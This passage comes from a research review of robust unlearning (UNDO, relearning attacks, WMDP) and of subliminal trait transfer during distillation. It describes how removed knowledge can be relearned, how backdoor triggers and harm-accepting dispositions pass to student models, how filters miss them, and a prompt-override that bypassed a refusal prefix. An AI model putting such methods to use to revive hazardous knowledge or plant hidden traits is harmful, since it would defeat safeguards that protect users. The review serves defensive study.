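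$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ is the mixing coefficient. At $\alpha=0$ the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model and gains no extra resistance. At $\alpha=1$ none of the old weights remain, and if $\beta$ is also 1 the student is randomly initialised as usual. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight becomes 40 per cent of its old value plus 6 per cent of a random draw. The damaged student then learns from the intact unlearned teacher until it regains 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

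To compare settings, Lee and colleagues measured performance $P$ on the removed material under a relearning attack and computed

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

which is 0 for a student no more resistant than the unlearned model and 1 for one as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. For Korean, $R$ rose roughly in line with computation, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. The noise scale mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered training at 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

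At $\alpha=0.6$, recovery took about 35 per cent of the pretraining data for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. After 500 steps of relearning, these students still did better than models protected by SAM or RepNoise. SAM trains a model to tolerate small changes in its weights, while RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representation of the unwanted material.

The steady rise with $\alpha$ fits the view that copied weights carry the ability. But a more heavily damaged student also trains for longer, so the UNDO results alone can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the extra training. The oracle experiment helps separate them, because the student with copied weights went through a full pass of distillation and still relearned quickly.

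Reaching half the robustness of filtered training takes about 30 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch. A commenter on the blog post called this "brutally expensive" and said one might have hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1 per cent. The researchers replied that their attack was severe, since even the arithmetic oracle reached 50 per cent accuracy under it, and that developers who distil their models anyway would need less extra computation. They were surprised that full distillation took as much computation as pretraining, and suspected that they had undertrained the original models. If so, the percentages may not hold for a model trained for longer.

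Lee's essay says that robust unlearning requires damage, but that damage alone is not enough because the developer still has to restore the wanted abilities and check that the unwanted one does not return. He also suspects that no method using little compute will ever be robust. The experiments give some support for this, but they can't rule out damage aimed at the weights that matter most, which several commenters thought could take far less compute.

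### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which uses questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They used the biology and cybersecurity parts and Gemma-2-2B, an openly available model with about two billion parameters. After unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU, they set $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, which shrinks every weight by a quarter, and then distilled. They then ran seven kinds of relearning attack, each at several learning rates.

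UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods, but the students scored 4.88 per cent lower on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model that has lost general knowledge should also do worse on WMDP, so some of the apparent robustness may come from that loss. When Lee and colleagues plotted resistance to relearning against MMLU accuracy, UNDO did about as well as its competitors, whereas it had been clearly ahead on Korean and arithmetic.

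They could not use more damage, because the student did not recover from it:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, since each question has four answers. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion on which Gemma-2-2B was originally trained, and they expect that companies with more computing power and the original data would do better. That is reasonable, but the evidence for the study's central result, the robustness of students with random weights, still comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

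### Tests from 2026

Lee and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Studies from the following year confirm the weakness it tries to fix more than they confirm its remedy. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a new unlearning method and tests it on models of one and three billion parameters. A single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts weakened both this method and PDU, a strong competitor. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), methods related to RMU lost their effect completely after fine-tuning on a small number of removed or closely related examples.

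In *Beyond Forgetting*, irrelevant examples did not bring back the unlearned knowledge, but in Stable Diffusion, training on pictures of ten celebrities brought back other celebrities who had been erased. This may mean that edits to image models are more fragile, though pictures of other celebrities are closer to the erased material than irrelevant text is.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, distilled an unlearned teacher into a student with copied weights. Their teacher is the original model plus a correction from two small models, one trained with the unwanted material and one without it. A model's logits are its scores for the next token before conversion to probabilities. With $\ell_P$ for the original model's logits, $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$ for those of the small models with and without the material, and $\gamma$ for the strength, the teacher uses

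$$\ell_P+\gamma(\ell_q-\ell_p)$$

The correction works much like negative guidance in an image model. To avoid running three networks at once, Merchant and Levy trained the original model to match the corrected outputs on the text to be forgotten. When prompted repeatedly, the student produced the forgotten facts no more often than a model retrained without them.

That is weak evidence against Lee and colleagues, because their own student with copied weights would probably have passed such a test too. Its outputs matched the oracle's, and its Korean returned only after retraining. Repeated prompting does not change the weights, so it cannot show whether Merchant and Levy's student would relearn quickly.

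*DUET* (2026) distills a student from a teacher that refuses questions about Harry Potter because of a prefix added to its prompt. A prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions overrode the prefix but didn't work on the student, which had the refusal in its weights. Distillation can therefore make an edit harder to bypass with prompts, even if the underlying knowledge remains.

### Comparison with the edited image teacher

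The language and image experiments differ in at least six ways, and researchers have varied few of them on their own:

| | Language students of Lee and colleagues | Student of the edited FLUX Dev | Varied separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, or a damaged copy | The edited teacher's | In language models only |
| Distillation data | Unwanted material left in | Explicit images filtered out | Informally, with language models |
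| Measure | Relearning speed | Unsafe rate on explicit prompts | Not on the same image student |
| Effect of editing on the teacher | Up to 99% of the ability gone (MaxEnt, arithmetic) | 68% of unsafe images gone | Only by comparing methods |
| Size | 100 to 300 million parameters; 2 billion for WMDP | 12 billion | Not apart from the amount of training |
| Student's task | The same as the teacher's | Much longer sampling steps | No |

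Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A student can behave well on ordinary prompts but relearn quickly, as the copied student did with Korean, and another could produce some nudity from the start but be slow to relearn the rest. Nobody has run a relearning test on the student distilled from the edited FLUX Dev, so that student's unsafe rate does not contradict what Lee and colleagues found about relearning.

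Initialisation is the best-tested difference. Copied weights can explain why an image student has a dormant concept, but they can't by themselves explain why a student draws more nudity than its edited teacher before anyone has tried to revive the concept. When Lee and colleagues gave a student copied weights, it stayed as poor at Korean as its teacher until the attack began.

The distillation data could explain this better. The language students trained on Korean passages, so the loss penalized them whenever their response to Korean drifted from the teacher's. The filtered images used for FLUX SCFM and the everyday photographs used for the pruned student provided few inputs that would have revealed such a drift. To test this, a developer could distil the edited teacher into two students with the same starting weights, one with prompts for nudity in its training data and one without. Only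 the prompts would have to be explicit, because the edited teacher can supply the training targets.

How much the edit removed from the teacher probably matters too. Even RMU on arithmetic, the weak case, removed 92 per cent of the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division, while the edit to FLUX Dev removed 68 per cent of the unsafe images. The two percentages measure different things, but starting a student from random weights would not protect it from learning nudity that its teacher still draws.

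Size is the hardest difference to judge. Lee and colleagues got weaker results with the larger language model, but they also distilled it far less relative to its original training, so the weaker results may not be due to size. A diffusion model with a few hundred million parameters, far smaller than FLUX Dev, would be enough to test image students that start from random weights, if those students underwent both the unsafe-rate test and the relearning test.

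## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that don't mention the trait. Filtering distillation data may therefore fail to keep out an unwanted trait, even when the remaining examples are harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, but one experiment has followed a trait from text into generated pictures.

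### A preference carried by numbers

In the best-known version of the experiment, the teacher is a language model with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. The prompt tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then receives a few random numbers and continues the sequence. The experimenters discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, so no mention of owls remains in the data.

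The student is the same model without the system prompt. It trains on the filtered sequences and then answers questions about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that it named the teacher's animal more often than before training. To see what training on numbers does by itself, they trained a control student on numbers from a model without the trait. They also reported that traits can transfer through computer code and written reasoning, and that misaligned behaviour can transfer as well as preferences.

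The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the openly available Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for only a few animals, including cats and pandas. A student did not acquire the trait if its base model differed from the teacher's.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher in weight space, whatever the training data. This statement of the theorem comes from Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

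A simplified version shows why. Suppose both models start with the weights $\theta_0$, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $s$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

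$$\delta=s\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\Delta$$

The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=s\,\mathbb{E}_x\left\|J(x)\Delta\right\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student further from the teacher. It brings the student closer unless the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on any training input. If the teacher learned its trait in one small gradient step on some loss, $\Delta$ points downhill on that loss, so the student's step tends to lower it too, even if every training input is a list of numbers.

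The argument holds only if the teacher and student share starting weights, the changes are small, and the student matches the teacher's outputs directly. With different starting weights, the student has a different $J(x)$ and the dot product is no longer a squared length, so it could be negative. This fits the finding that students with other base models did not acquire the trait.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the weights as a whole, not to each trait. In the earlier two-number model, for example, a student that starts at zero and is trained on data with no trace of style moves towards its teacher only in content. Egan and colleagues therefore go beyond the theorem when they conclude that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry that trait.

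A prompted teacher doesn't strictly meet the conditions either, because its weights are the same as the student's starting weights and only its instructions differ. The theorem applies to it only if the prompt acts like a small change in the weights.

### Replication and the dispute over LoRA

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report the most direct replication in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, and added Ministral-8B. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and filtering and sampling left 10,000 for training. The control student trained on numbers that the same model generated without a system prompt.

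The effect appeared in Qwen and more weakly in Gemma, but hardly at all in Ministral. Within Qwen, students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did, while preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. The student whose teacher favoured Trump mentioned him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student.

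Training on a prompted teacher's numbers also made the student less likely to answer in a valid form. In the animal test, only about half of Qwen's replies were valid, compared with about 99 per cent for the control. Using chess moves instead of numbers weakened the effect, but using single digits instead of three-digit numbers strengthened it. Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

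Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how the student is trained. The rank of a LoRA correction is the width of its two matrices, which limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at many ranks and measured the percentage of answers containing the teacher's animal:

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
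|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect is weak at the lowest LoRA ranks, peaks at a rank that differs between animals, and weakens at higher ranks. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

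The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students in the table trained and answered with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name. Without that prompt, only 2.6 per cent of the rank-8 cat student's answers named cats. This figure stayed between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent at every rank from 2 to 256, so it is probably the model's usual rate without a prompt. Switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

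These results make the failed transfers in the replication harder to interpret. Van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8 throughout, but in the table the effect for eagles, owls and wolves peaks at higher ranks, so Ministral might show the effect at another rank. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the original results with GPT models depended on LoRA.

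Part of the disagreement may come from counting sampled answers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instead measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. With this measure, they found consistent patterns in all five models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, in which Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect. However, the measure would also register a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which no user would notice.

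A student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald, for example, Qwen's probability for "green" rose more than its probability for "emerald". Some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait in 678 of 900 cases. The teacher's trait gained the most in the remaining 25 per cent or so, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a related one that has strengthened more.

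### A disposition in ordinary answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people to reach its goal, and the other learned to avoid it. These two teachers and the unchanged Qwen3-32B then answered science and reasoning questions step by step. Such answers are more ordinary training data than lists of random numbers, which few developers use.

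Tang and Yen kept a question only if every teacher, including a control version trained on neutral scenarios, gave at least one correct answer. The resulting data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They then trained students with different base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. To test the students, they used scenarios in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the two students with the largest effects avoided harm:

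| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unchanged teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The order was the same for Ministral-8B. The students also improved on the kind of questions they had trained on, so a developer who tested only useful ability would have seen nothing wrong. When the teachers were versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. The teachers' dispositions had no consistent effect on whether students complied with openly harmful requests.

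Tang and Yen's experiment may involve a broader kind of transfer than the theorem describes, which could explain why these results seem to contradict the need for a shared base model. A worked answer contains much more information than a list of numbers, including the teacher's choice of words and considerations, and a student from another family can learn from those choices in the ordinary way.

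The researchers traced part of the signal to particular tokens. At each position, they gave the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers the same preceding text and checked whether the two would choose different next tokens. The teachers differed at about 2 per cent of positions, often on ordinary words. Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the teachers' students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not meaningfully reduce the gap for either model.

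Rewriting the answers with another model didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen tried three rewriters with three students, and in all nine pairings the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. They then gave the students safety training after distillation, using examples of preferred and rejected responses. This raised harm avoidance, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still scored 12.8 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 7.0 points (Granite) below those of the unchanged teacher.

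In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the tokens they had chosen. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4 per cent of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 per cent with the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, the figures were 33.4 and 42.5 per cent. This setup is the closest to diffusion distillation, in which the teacher often makes predictions for inputs it didn't create.

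### From number sequences to pictures

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether a trait learned from numbers could appear in generated images. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts pictures, because the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1 uses it as a text encoder. Each teacher's system prompt told it to love a particular animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. They trained each student with a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 100,000 number sequences from one teacher.

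The researchers then replaced Qwen-Image's text encoder with the student and left the diffusion network unchanged. They had distilled the component that reads the prompt, not the image generator itself. The table shows how much more often the student's trait appeared than with the original encoder, in percentage points:

| Student's trait | Prompt | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
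| Cat | "My favorite animal." | +5.7 | 0.0 to 11.5 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Lion | "My favorite animal." | +4.7 | 1.0 to 9.4 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| Colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes, such as "A garden." | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Patterns | The same 16 scenes | −1.6 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

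On one prompt each, cat and owl students produced their animal 8.3 percentage points more often, on average, than students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, and did so in all five repetitions. Cat students produced more cats but not more lions. These controls support a real effect, though the prompts suited the animals, which may have made it larger. Over a broader set of 15 prompts, cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 5.3 percentage points.

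Art styles, which are more relevant to whether a student inherits a painter's style, barely changed, although the style students' internal representations of unrelated images moved about 9 per cent of the way towards those of images in the teacher's style. Amjith and colleagues attribute the difference to where in the prompt the shift occurs. The student adds much the same vector to every token, and a shift spread over the whole prompt can change which animal appears. A colour depends mainly on the noun, and a style mainly on a word such as "picture", so changing either requires a large shift at one position.

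They tested this explanation by adding the average change from the cat students to every token in the original encoder. This raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 points without any training, slightly more than the students themselves did. The students' vectors also resembled the effect of their teachers' system prompts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63. This makes it more plausible to treat a prompt as a small change the student can learn.

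The style test covered only watercolour, line drawing, pixel art and stained glass, with no named painter and no explicit content. Results for nudity might be closer to those for animals than to those for styles, because nudity is part of what a picture shows, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

Students mainly picked up the teacher's topic, not its opinion of the topic. Students of a teacher prompted to hate cats still produced more cats, by 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 points on prompts about a hated one. For students of a teacher prompted to love cats, the increases were 16.5 and 25.2 points. The system prompt for hatred also included an instruction to think about cats all the time, so a teacher that avoided the subject might have a different effect.

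The experiment is also evidence against the claim that subliminal learning is only a LoRA artefact. Training all the language-model weights of two cat students raised the share of cats by 21.4 points on one prompt, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students on the same prompt and noise. This was a small test of one trait, and the students had ten times as many number sequences as those of Nief and colleagues, but it shows that LoRA isn't always necessary. The sensitivity to rank and system prompt that Nief and colleagues found may be limited to certain models, amounts of data and ways of measuring the trait.

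### Separating the teacher from the data

When the data do contain the unwanted behaviour, a student may learn it from the data rather than inherit it from the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two sources for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The teachers refused ordinary requests that contained a rare string. Sumit and colleagues distilled them into smaller models on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string.

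The researchers compared these students with two reference students. One had no teacher and trained on the same prompts with human-written answers, plus the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. The other, a text-only student, was trained on the teacher's answers but not its probabilities. They scored each model by how often the exact string caused a refusal, minus how often similar strings did.

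With the string at the end of the request, distilled Llama students averaged 0.91 and those without a teacher averaged 0.89, so the data alone were almost enough. Qwen students averaged 0.51 with full distillation, 0.40 with only the teacher's text and 0.01 without a teacher. The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on identical refusals for the triggered prompts, and only the training answers to the other 2,850 prompts differed. The teacher's ordinary answers therefore helped the small Qwen model learn the backdoor, perhaps because they were easier to imitate than human writing.

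When no training prompt contained the string, the distilled students scored close to zero in all three model families, so this backdoor did not pass through unrelated data. This doesn't conflict with the original findings on subliminal learning, because the students had different base models from their teachers. The no-teacher control showed that 150 examples could teach the behavior without the Llama teacher, which an auditor would otherwise have blamed.

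### Limits of filtering and the missing diffusion tests

Most filters check whether an example mentions or shows the unwanted attribute, so they find nothing in the number sequences and science answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. A stronger classifier might do better, but it would need examples from a teacher already known to have the trait. Masking the tokens on which two teachers disagree has a similar requirement, and it removed only part of the effect in Tang and Yen's experiment.

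Developers can also look for the trait in the student's weights. The "weight lens" of Amjith and colleagues ranks words by how strongly a LoRA correction writes along each word's direction in the model. Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them, including the colour students whose trait barely showed in pictures. Egan and colleagues search without a word list. They train the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and look for the direction that recurs most evenly in the weight changes. They assume that the trait transfers more evenly than any useful ability, and they tested the method on animal preferences in a language model.

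None of these studies trained a diffusion student. Diffusion students often start with the weights of a teacher that already has the unwanted attribute, so they don't need a hidden signal to acquire it. Subliminal learning would matter more if the teacher acquired the attribute after the student's starting weights were copied. To test whether it occurs in diffusion models, a developer could teach SDXL an invented style, then train a copy of the original SDXL to match the altered model's predictions on ordinary photographs and captions. A control student would be trained the same way, but with the original SDXL as its teacher. If only the first student could then draw in the invented style, it must have learned the style from the altered model's predictions.

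The result is hard to predict. A noise prediction contains thousands of exact values, so it could carry more information about the teacher than a few sampled numbers. But if learning the style changed the teacher's predictions only for prompts that name the style, the student would learn almost nothing about it from the teacher's predictions on ordinary photographs.

The same experiment could test whether an edit transfers from teacher to student. If the teacher had nudity erased and the student started from the original weights, training the student to match the teacher's predictions on harmless images might make it safer. The student distilled from the edited FLUX Dev doesn't test this, because it started with the edited weights.
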